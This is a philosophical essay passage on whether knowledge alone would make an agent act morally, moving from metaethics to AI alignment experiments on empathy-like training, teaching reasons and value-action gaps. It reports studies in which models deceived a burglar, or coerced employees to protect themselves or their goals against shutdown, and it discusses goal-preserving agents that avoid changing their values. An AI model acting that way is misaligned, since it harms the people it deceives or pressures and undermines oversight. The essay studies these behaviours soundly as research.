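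Huemer (2013), in *An Ontological Proof of Moral Realism*, develops a similar argument from what he calls the Probabilistic Reasons Principle. According to this principle, you have a reason to do something if three conditions hold:

- If you knew that a certain claim was true, this would give you a reason to do it.
- If you knew that the claim was false, this would give you no reason not to do it.
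- You have some reason to believe the claim.

For example, Jack likes firing his gun in random directions in the woods. If he knew that a bullet would hit someone, he would have a reason not to fire, so even a small chance of hitting someone gives him some reason not to. Huemer applies the same reasoning to the claim that torturing babies is objectively wrong. If we knew this was true, we would have a reason not to torture babies, and if we knew it was false, we would still have no reason to torture them. Since the claim might be true, we have a reason not to torture them. Huemer argues that this reason does not depend on anyone's interests, desires or attitudes, and concludes that there is at least one objective moral reason. Francén (2024) replies that Huemer has not shown the reason to be independent of attitudes, partly because some of Huemer's arguments are about the wrong kind of independence.

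The objection that Huemer takes most seriously is more relevant to motivation. Someone who avoids an act only because there *might* be a reason against it seems to have a general goal of doing what she has most reason to do. If this goal is a desire that some people happen to lack, the argument will not apply to them. Huemer replies with his own button case, in which God tells you that you have most reason overall to push the button, but for reasons you do not currently recognise. Huemer thinks it would be rational to push, and that only the general goal could motivate you to do so. He concludes that having this goal is part of being rational.

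Huemer's argument is about which reasons agents have, but Campolo needs to show what they will do. Even if Huemer is right, an agent without the motive would not acquire it by learning that rational agents have it. Similarly, in Lewis Carroll's dialogue, the Tortoise accepts Achilles's premises but still doesn't draw the conclusion.

O'Neill (2023), in *A Normativity Wager for Skeptics*, imagines a sceptic who has no opinion about whether there are any reasons for action or what they would be. The sceptic can try to comply with whatever reasons she may have, or not try. Only trying could lead to anything of value, and O'Neill claims that considering this would motivate her to try, even if she remained a sceptic. O'Neill proposes that all biological agents capable of representing value have a psychological mechanism that makes them prefer an option with possible value to one with none. If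 so, the wager works on them because of a built-in tendency, which a mind that did not evolve might lack.

This wager also does not show that the sceptic should be moral. O'Neill allows that the sceptic's reasons, if she has any, might be to follow the Bible, to maximise her own happiness in the year she is 23, or to make the surface of the earth as purple as possible. Pascal's wager has a similar weakness, because someone who bets on the Christian God may offend another god who turns out to exist instead.

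Campolo replies that the alternatives are not equally convincing. Only an equally good case for increasing everyone's suffering, or for making sure not to reduce it, would cancel out the moral view. The moral view starts from something evident, that feeling good feels better than feeling bad, and he knows of no comparable starting point for the opposite views. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about purple paint.

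It is a weaker answer to the egoist, who starts from the same evident fact. The table compares an act that would cause the agent 1 unit of suffering and spare others 100 with one that would cause the agent 100 units and spare others 150.

| View | Value of the cheap act | Value of the costly act |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's suffering matters equally | +99 | +50 |
| Nothing matters | None | None |
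| Only the agent's own suffering matters | −1 | −100 |

If the agent gives the moral view a probability of *p* and egoism a probability of *e*, and weighs both on the same scale, it does the act that requires a small sacrifice as long as 99*p* is more than *e*. It does the act that requires a large sacrifice only if 50*p* is more than 100*e*, which means it must think the moral view more than twice as likely as egoism. A small probability that the moral view is true is therefore no longer always enough to make the agent act on it. Campolo accepts that the agent would have to weigh the two views, and he guesses that the moral view would seem stronger to an agent that knew enough.

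The wager also assumes that nothing except objective importance has any worth. A woman who thinks that nothing matters objectively may still love her children and dislike pain. She would not consider these concerns worthless, and she may see no reason to give them up for something that probably doesn't exist. The wager can move her only if she already cares about what might matter in itself. An agent that wanted only paperclips might be able to state the wager correctly and estimate all the probabilities without caring about the outcome.

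### Living through other people's pain

People who behave cruelly seem to be obvious counterexamples to Campolo's claim, since many of them know they are causing pain. He replies that they know far less than a conscious agent could learn. He asks us to imagine the most immoral person we can, and suppose that this person spends a week going through the worst experiences any human has ever had, one after another. Would that person behave the same way afterwards? Campolo also asks what such a person would do after a week of experiencing the world as somebody who is not antisocial, if a pill could make the change permanent.

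In a later version of the argument, Campolo imagines a "consciousness device" that lets an agent temporarily have another being's experiences and remember them afterwards. This fits Wang's view that a person has to feel pain to know it. But the device seems to be a perfect source of affective empathy, since it makes the agent feel exactly what someone else feels. If agents would act well only after using it, Campolo may have shown that they need empathy.

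The answer depends on how the week changes the man. He might learn how bad such pain is and conclude that he should not cause it, as Campolo expects. Or the thought of hurting anyone might distress him so much that he stops doing it, which would be an incentive, like the shock that teaches a dog to avoid an electric fence. Or he might pick up other people's desires along with their experiences. Living through a mother's fear for her child involves wanting the child to be safe, and he could keep some of that wish when he returns to his own life.

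We can at least imagine a test in which, after the week, the man takes one drug that leaves his memories intact but stops them upsetting him, and another that removes any fondness he has acquired for the people whose lives he shared. Nobody knows whether he would still refuse to hurt anyone. If he refused because he knew what it would be like for them, then knowledge was enough, and empathy was a way of finding something out, as it is in Hildebrand's reading of Kant. If he went back to his old behaviour, he needed the feelings as well as the information.

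The device also does not obviously favour kindness. A kind woman who used it would experience a torturer's enjoyment and a miser's indifference, and learn how sensible selfishness can seem from the inside. Campolo expects her to judge the moral view better supported than the others she had tried, but knowing what everyone feels does not guarantee that judgement.

Campolo suggests that an agent may not need to be conscious to get the necessary knowledge. An unconscious AI system could build a conscious one that it had reason to trust, and ask it whether feeling good feels better than feeling bad. This avoids the worry about empathy, because the unconscious system would never feel anything. But it makes the knowledge very easy to get. Psychopathic offenders have heard many times that pain feels bad, and have felt pain themselves. If a reliable report is enough, it is hard to explain why they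 behave as they do, unless they also need to think about it for much longer or their reasoning is faulty in some other way.

### The conscious paperclip maker

The best-known example of a capable but dangerous AI system is an imaginary one that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because its goal is to make them. Critics of Campolo's argument have raised a similar case, in which a machine with a perfect model of the world works out how many stamps each possible output would bring it and always chooses the output that brings the most. The machine would know everything about suffering, but this knowledge would not change how it chooses.

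Campolo agrees that such a machine is possible but says his argument doesn't apply to it because it isn't a conscious agent. He doubts that it thinks anything is important, even stamps. He argues that a conscious paperclip maker, which he names Clipponscious, must be ignorant in some way. It might not know enough about experience and other minds, might not realise that it could be wrong about paperclips, or might not know how to change its own future behaviour. He thinks that if it knew all of this, it would eventually stop making paperclips, however much it liked them.

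Understanding why we care about something may not change how much we care about it. A mother can know that she would have loved a different child if it had been hers, and that her love has a biological explanation, without concluding that she should love all children equally or thinking that hers is worth more than the others. Clipponscious might likewise understand exactly why it cares about paperclips and still care about them. Campolo replies that an agent able to change its own biases would need some reason to keep them, and that if it had none, even a slight chance that some biases really are better than others would decide which ones it should have. This is the wager again, and it would move Clipponscious only if Clipponscious cared about that chance more than about paperclips.

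Clipponscious might also refuse to learn. Nick Bostrom pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep that goal, because an agent that still has the goal later is more likely to achieve it. If Clipponscious expected the consciousness device to turn it against paperclips, it would leave the device alone. Campolo could still be right, since he claims only that agents would act morally *if* they had the knowledge. But a dangerous agent could stay dangerous by avoiding that knowledge.

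### A smaller class of agents

Campolo is not extremely confident in his claim, and he describes several ways in which it could be wrong. Perhaps no agent acts morally through knowledge alone, so that all of them need incentives such as empathy. Perhaps conscious AI systems would all become rational egoists. He thinks it more likely, if he is wrong, that only some agents act morally when they know enough, and that at least some people are among them. In his follow-up, he gives conditions for belonging to this group:

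- The agent's model of the world is complex enough to include the things that might be important, such as other minds or its own future.
- The agent reasons about what to do, and this reasoning can affect its actions whatever the topic. A system that can act only on reasoning about how to make paperclips does not qualify.
- What the agent recognises as important has at least some influence on what it does.

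The last condition excludes amoralists. It also requires what a Humean would call a desire, or at least a disposition that works like one. Campolo no longer has to explain how a judgement about what matters can lead to action, because the condition admits only agents for whom it does.

The remaining claim is that these agents would agree about what matters. Campolo thinks that after enough reflection they would all want less suffering and more well-being for everyone. He points out that views about what matters have nearly always treated good and bad experiences as important, and that divine punishment would make no sense otherwise. But people who believe in hell think that some suffering is deserved and *ought* to happen. They understand that it is terrible for the sinner, and that is why it works as punishment. An agent could therefore take valence very seriously without wanting everyone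 to feel good.

Agents in this group might need only a little moral motivation at first. Campolo imagines a range from agents that never act on what they think important to agents that act on nothing else, with people somewhere in between. An agent that can modify itself may move along this range. If it judges that reducing suffering is important but notices it often does something else, it has a reason to make itself more consistent. This could turn a weak influence of judgement on action into a strong one. But the same process would make an agent more thoroughly selfish if it had concluded that only its own welfare was worth pursuing.

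### Superintelligent beings

Peter Singer cautiously hopes that very intelligent beings would be good. In *The Most Good You Can Do*, he suggests that highly developed reasoning makes it easier to take an impartial view of ethics. If so, there is some reason to believe that superintelligent beings "will do the most good they possibly can", even if people make no special effort to ensure it. This hope, like his reply to Sidgwick, rests on the idea that reason supports impartial concern rather than self-interest. But the effective altruists he admires seem to have ordinary empathic concern, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a being without it would act.

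Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent system might therefore have the goal of curing diseases, counting grains of sand or making paperclips. This seems to contradict Singer, but Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, not wisdom or moral understanding.

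He also says the thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully comprehends them. A system might be superb at planning and still lack an ability it needs for full comprehension. Bostrom and Campolo can therefore both be right. They would disagree only about whether a conscious agent could understand everything Campolo asks for and still want nothing but paperclips. The thesis also covers only what is possible, not how often great intelligence and terrible goals would occur together.

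The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2019) rejects the orthogonality thesis but does not share Singer's optimism. He argues that a superintelligence would pursue only a goal that made sense within its understanding of the world and of itself. It could question the goal its makers gave it, as people question what their parents taught them. If there are objective facts about what one ought to do, Totschnig expects it to discover them and set its goals accordingly. If human values are products of human evolution, its values would come from its own development and might be very different from ours. If all value is arbitrary, it might pick a goal arbitrarily, or become a nihilist and do nothing.

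Only one of these outcomes would please Singer, and even then Totschnig has to assume that discovering a moral fact is enough to make the superintelligence act on it. Campolo would add that the superintelligence might discover something that matters more than anything people know about. Human experience could be a tiny part of what conscious beings can experience, and agents familiar with the rest might have priorities we would not understand at first. He expects they would still count suffering as bad and could explain the rest to us or let us experience it. Until they did, people would struggle to tell a machine that had learned more about what matters from one that had gone wrong.

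## Do artificial agents need built-in moral drives?

Designers of AI systems have to choose how to make them behave well before anyone knows whether knowledge alone is enough. They could give a system human-like drives, teach it why some conduct is right, or leave out moral instructions and let it learn what matters. The third approach is still only a design. Researchers have begun to test the other two, mostly on language models, which are programs that learn to predict text before companies train them to answer questions and carry out tasks.

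### Social instincts as rewards

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, thinks that people care about one another because of rewards that their own brains generate. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into a part that learns throughout life, mainly the cortex, and a part that genes largely fix, in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The fixed part sends out rewards that train the learning part. This is easy to understand for sugar, because the tongue can detect it. It is harder to see how genes could make a woman feel bad when her brother loses his job, since nobody is born with a detector for unemployment. Byrnes suggests roughly the following process:

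1. The fixed part can crudely detect other people, for instance from a face or a voice. The learning part comes to predict these signals, so merely thinking about someone can set them off.
2. The learning part also learns to predict the woman's own bodily reactions, such as tensing up when something bad happens to her.
3. When she thinks about her brother's news, some of the same predictions become active, because she represents his distress much as she represents her own.
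4. The fixed part now receives a sign of distress together with a sign that she is thinking about another person. If she likes him, it makes the thought unpleasant. If he were an enemy, it might make the thought pleasant.

In two essays from 2025, Byrnes distinguishes this "sympathy reward" from an "approval reward", which people get from believing that someone they respect would think well of them. He argues that approval reward works even when nobody is watching, and that it explains why people take pride in living up to their principles. If so, Kant's grieving philanthropist still had an incentive to help after he lost his sympathy. Byrnes expects that an AI system that learned the way the brain does, but had neither reward, would treat people ruthlessly.

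Byrnes calls his account a sketch, and nobody has traced the circuits it describes. Even if it correctly explains where human concern comes from, it doesn't show whether other minds could do without that concern. Engineers who copied these rewards might also copy their faults. A system with a sympathy reward could learn to ignore victims, as people in personal distress often do, and one with an approval reward could learn to flatter.

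### Artificial empathy

Other researchers want to build empathy in more directly. In *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021) argue that moral decisions require empathy and that "all machines by default are psychopaths". In their example, an AI system calculates that population growth may lead to human extinction, so it releases a virus that sterilises half the people it infects. They think most people would reject this plan because they imagine its effect on themselves and those they love. But a person could also reject it on the principle that nobody may sterilise people without their consent, so the example doesn't show that a machine would need empathy to reject the plan.

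Some proposals start with a machine's own needs. Kingson Man and the neurologist Antonio Damasio suggested in 2019 that machines should have to keep a virtual body within safe limits, as animals do with their own bodies. This would make the machines vulnerable and might help them respond to others with empathy. Vulnerability would give a machine a reason to look after itself, but the machine would need something more to care about anyone else.

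Mirror neurons are brain cells that are active both when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for similar patterns in small neural networks. Wyrick trained the networks on a simple game about two characters, Frog and Toad, in which a loss of energy stood for distress. Networks of a suitable size developed shared patterns for their own distress and the other character's if the game linked the two characters' fortunes. A network that is too large can memorise each situation separately. Wyrick reports that the shared patterns supported cooperation, but the networks learned by supervised learning, in which a trainer supplies the correct answers, so their cooperation is weak evidence of a motive like empathy.

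Marc Carauleanu and colleagues tried something similar with full-sized language models in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). They gave each model pairs of sentences that differed mainly in whether they were about the model or about someone else, and trained it until its internal activity was more alike for both. Before and after this training, they tested the models with a scenario in which a man who wants to steal a valuable object asks which of two rooms to go to. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, misled him 73.6% of the time before training and 17.2% afterwards. Two larger models misled him every time before training, and 9.3% and 2.7% of the time afterwards.

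These are large changes, but they may have little to do with concern for others. To deceive someone, a model has to keep track of the difference between its aims and that person's, so training that blurs this difference could make it worse at deception without making it kinder. The test is also an odd measure of morality, because the honest answer helps a burglar, and an agent that cared about the owner might well send the burglar to the wrong room.

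### Teaching reasons

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, relies partly on explaining to Claude why it should act well. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 contains a few absolute prohibitions, but most of it describes the values and judgement that Anthropic hopes Claude will have, and gives reasons for them. One reason for this approach is that a model trained on a narrow rule may learn more than its makers intended. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help to everyone who is upset, even when this does not serve the person, may learn to put protecting itself first in general. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when Claude's own ethical reasoning seems to favour doing so, because training may have left unnoticed flaws in that reasoning.

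Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared teaching by example with teaching by explanation. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI system at a company can protect itself or its goals by harming someone. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar cases in which the system behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. Training it on examples in which the system behaved just as well but also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced the rate to about 3%.

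In another set of examples, which was less like the test, a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. This set matched the best result from the original kind of example, a rate of about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much text. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite the advice to fit the constitution, since the rate was 19% without that step. Practice in advising other people therefore changed the model's own behaviour, which a career in ethics does not seem to do for professors.

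This result doesn't establish that the reasons persuaded the model. Kutasov and colleagues generated the examples with ethical reasoning by instructing Claude to be open and to oppose deception, then removed the instructions before training. The examples may therefore have expressed different values as well as more reasoning. This kind of training also makes a model more likely to produce text like the examples without presenting it with an argument that it can accept or reject.

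An explanation can help just by showing which lesson to draw. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on documents that explained a preference for certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents attributed the preference to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same statements about cheese. The first copy went on to favour cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Since the method can teach either value, its success with moral values is not evidence that models are drawn to what is right.

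Li and colleagues also applied the method to dilemmas like those in the Claude experiments, using two larger models. Their documents explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and used Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about shutdown. The table shows how often the models misbehaved.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the following | 68% | 54% |
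| Examples of good conduct, with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Explanatory documents, then examples of good conduct | 5% | 7% |

The documents had much less effect without the examples. Qwen3-32B also did about as well without the documents when it had enough examples that included reasoning, so explanations may sometimes save effort without adding anything a model could not learn from examples.

Li and colleagues compared three versions of the same five rules: one bare, one with reasons, and one with many more detailed rules. Both longer versions improved behaviour. With the bare rules, models sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule so that it seemed to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed ones and 2% with the reasons. Explaining why a rule exists thus seems particularly good at preventing this kind of excuse, though more detailed rules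 also help.

### What models judge and what they do

The dilemmas in these experiments come from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies. Models often acknowledged that what they were about to do was unethical, and then did it. In an example that Kutasov and colleagues quote, a model calls coercing an employee "an ethical gray area" but goes ahead on the grounds that its main directive is to serve American interests. The model's moral judgement did not settle its decision, much like that of the man who concludes that he morally ought to repay a loan but that, all told, he ought not to. Written reasoning may not reflect what produced the behaviour, so we should be as careful with it as with a rescuer's explanation of why she helped.

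In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra asked models how far they agreed with 56 values, then had them choose between actions that expressed or violated those values, in scenarios covering 12 cultures and 11 social topics. The choices often failed to match the stated values. But the models were answering questions in both parts of the test, so it compared two kinds of judgement more than it compared judgement with conduct.

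A model may also know a set of values without applying them to itself. Models trained on documents about the constitution answered differently when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think?". The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that never misbehaved in these dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI system in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that it treated the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. Training on made-up stories about well-behaved AI systems, together with documents about the constitution, reduced one kind of misconduct from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not involve situations of that kind.

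Researchers can also change a model's internal states directly, and more precisely than they can change a person's. Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to concepts such as calm and desperation. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model misbehaved more often in one dilemma. Strengthening the pattern for calm had the opposite effect. They do not claim that the model feels anything. The experiment shows that states that function somewhat like emotions can affect a model's conduct, but the clearest effect came from a state that made its conduct worse. To find out whether good conduct depends on something like compassion, researchers would have to weaken the patterns related to concern for others, leave the model's moral judgements intact, and see whether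 it still behaved well.

### Agents that revise their own values

Michele Campolo, who argues that enough knowledge would make any conscious agent act morally, has also proposed a design for an artificial agent. He calls it a free agent because it can think for itself, even if its designers restrict what it can do. He wanted a system that, if built in 1500, could have worked out that witch-hunts were wrong even though nearly everyone around it disagreed.

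A free agent has a model of the world, which Campolo pictures as a map of possible situations joined by the actions that lead from one to another. Each situation has a value, and the agent tends to move towards higher values. Its designers choose the initial values. The agent also has a mental workspace where it can recall, compare and combine information, and it learns by practice which ways of doing this are useful. It sometimes uses this reasoning to change its values. For example, a delivery robot might start with a value of 10 for arriving early and 6 for arriving late. If it learned that the quick route meant running over people's feet, and concluded that their pain mattered more than a few minutes, it could lower the value of that route to −50 and take the longer one.

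The difficult step is from an agent's reaching a moral conclusion to its changing its values. Campolo considers the objection that a robot could learn everything about morality and still have no incentive to change its values. He answers with a story about a robot whose programmers have given it, as a joke, the belief that yellow is the most important colour. The belief has no effect until the programmers add a mechanism that looks for conflicts between the robot's actions and its beliefs about value, and rewrites its habits to fit those beliefs. The robot then puts on yellow shoes instead of red ones on New Year's Eve. In a free agent, the mechanism would use conclusions the agent had reached for itself instead of the silly belief.

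Campolo admits that an agent with this mechanism is not entirely free, because the mechanism did not come from its own experience. A Humean would call the mechanism a desire to do whatever the agent believes to be valuable. Even if it is one, it has very little content. It doesn't favour kindness over yellow shoes, so an agent with it would behave well only if it also reached the right conclusions about what is valuable.

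He expects a complex world and some education to lead the agent to those conclusions. The education could include showing it how its own behaviour works, having it read about ethics and asking it what matters. Much of this would pass on what people already believe. In comments on his proposal, Campolo adds that one way to get a moral agent is to give an AI system many human biases and guide it towards working out ethics on its own. He also thinks that people who care about snakes and insects would find caring harder if they lost their empathy, but would not stop. Like Kant's philanthropist, though, these people would have had years of empathy before they lost it.

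Byrnes told Campolo that he considers an agent's starting values extremely central. He doubts that a society of only intelligent psychopaths would make moral progress, and recalled stories of psychopathic people who learned what others value and used that knowledge to manipulate them. Such stories are weak evidence, and the young offenders treated at Mendota did become less violent, but Campolo had no experiment to counter the stories. He expects agents with different starting values to converge to some extent, but says he does not know how much.

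### What a fair test would need

Testing current language models cannot settle this disagreement. Models learn from human writing, in which people comfort one another, condemn cruelty and explain why they feel guilty. Companies then train them to be helpful and avoid harm. If a model refuses to hurt someone, it may be imitating the people it learned from or doing what its training rewarded. Bad behaviour is equally inconclusive, since models also learn from villains in novels, and their makers may have rewarded them for completing tasks regardless of the consequences.

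A fair test would need an agent that learned a lot about the world, including what other beings feel and want, without learning anyone's moral opinions. This would be hard to arrange, because ordinary descriptions are full of moral opinion. Words like "victim" and "bully", for example, imply a moral judgement. The agent would also have to learn without rewards for helping, pleasing or imitating people. It would have to be able to act on its conclusions about any topic. Otherwise, its failure to help would show only that its reasoning didn't influence its actions.

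Researchers would then let the agent help others by giving up some of whatever it had learned to pursue, and increase how much it had to give up, as Mao and colleagues did in their orchard. They would need to compare it with otherwise identical agents that knew less about others' welfare, and with agents that started with different rewards. If the more knowledgeable agents helped more, whatever their starting rewards, this would support Campolo. If they only became better at predicting and exploiting others, it would support Byrnes.

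Even then, a single agent that acted well would show only that some minds can do so without a drive to do good. A failure would count against the claim about knowledge only if both sides had agreed beforehand on how much knowledge is enough. Campolo accepts that it will count against him if AI systems never act morally without moral instructions, however many of them people build. He thinks it is too early to draw that conclusion from existing systems, because none of them is much like a conscious agent. Nobody can reliably tell whether a machine is conscious, and if one were, an experiment that taught it about suffering through its own experience could be cruel.

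### Can a system without feeling be a moral agent?

In *Moral zombies* (2021), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that a system that feels nothing could not be a moral agent, however well it behaved. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that functions exactly as a person does but has no experiences, and Véliz argues that algorithms are moral zombies. In her view, only a being that can feel pain and pleasure can understand what it means to cause them, and a moral agent has to "feel the pull" of reasons as well as react to them.

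Semler (2025) replies in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that none of the abilities moral agency seems to require needs consciousness. These abilities are acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding them. For example, a teacher's desire for a marker to write on a whiteboard need not feel like anything. An agent that had never felt pain would not know what pain feels like, but it could know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations and fulfil them.

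Critics compare an agent without feelings to a blind person with a device that identifies colours, as Michael Smith did with amoralists. Semler answers that the blind person does have the concept of red, and can even learn that blue makes people calm and why. This answer is convincing for colours but less so for the belief that causing pain is bad, because people may learn that partly from how pain feels. An agent without feelings would have to take someone's word for it or find another argument.

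If a zombie would do everything a person does, it would help just as reliably despite lacking feeling, and the dispute is about whether it deserves praise or blame. Semler allows that praise would be out of place if the purpose of praise were to make the agent happy, but thinks the agent could still be praiseworthy. Her example is an agent without consciousness that helps a stranger because it believes this is right and desires to do what is right. This agent still has desires, so a Humean could accept her whole argument.

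Somebody would have to build that desire into the agent, or it would have to come from somewhere else. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, agrees that moral agents need not be conscious, but argues that they must be both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons. Designed systems usually fail to be both. A system that defers to others for its moral views may respond to the right reasons, but it isn't responsible for what it does. Gudmunsen thinks the most promising solution is to let artificial organisms evolve until they respond to moral reasons by themselves. Their values would then not be their designers'. But if Alger and Weibull are right that natural selection favours some degree of universalising, such organisms might well evolve a moral bias of their own.
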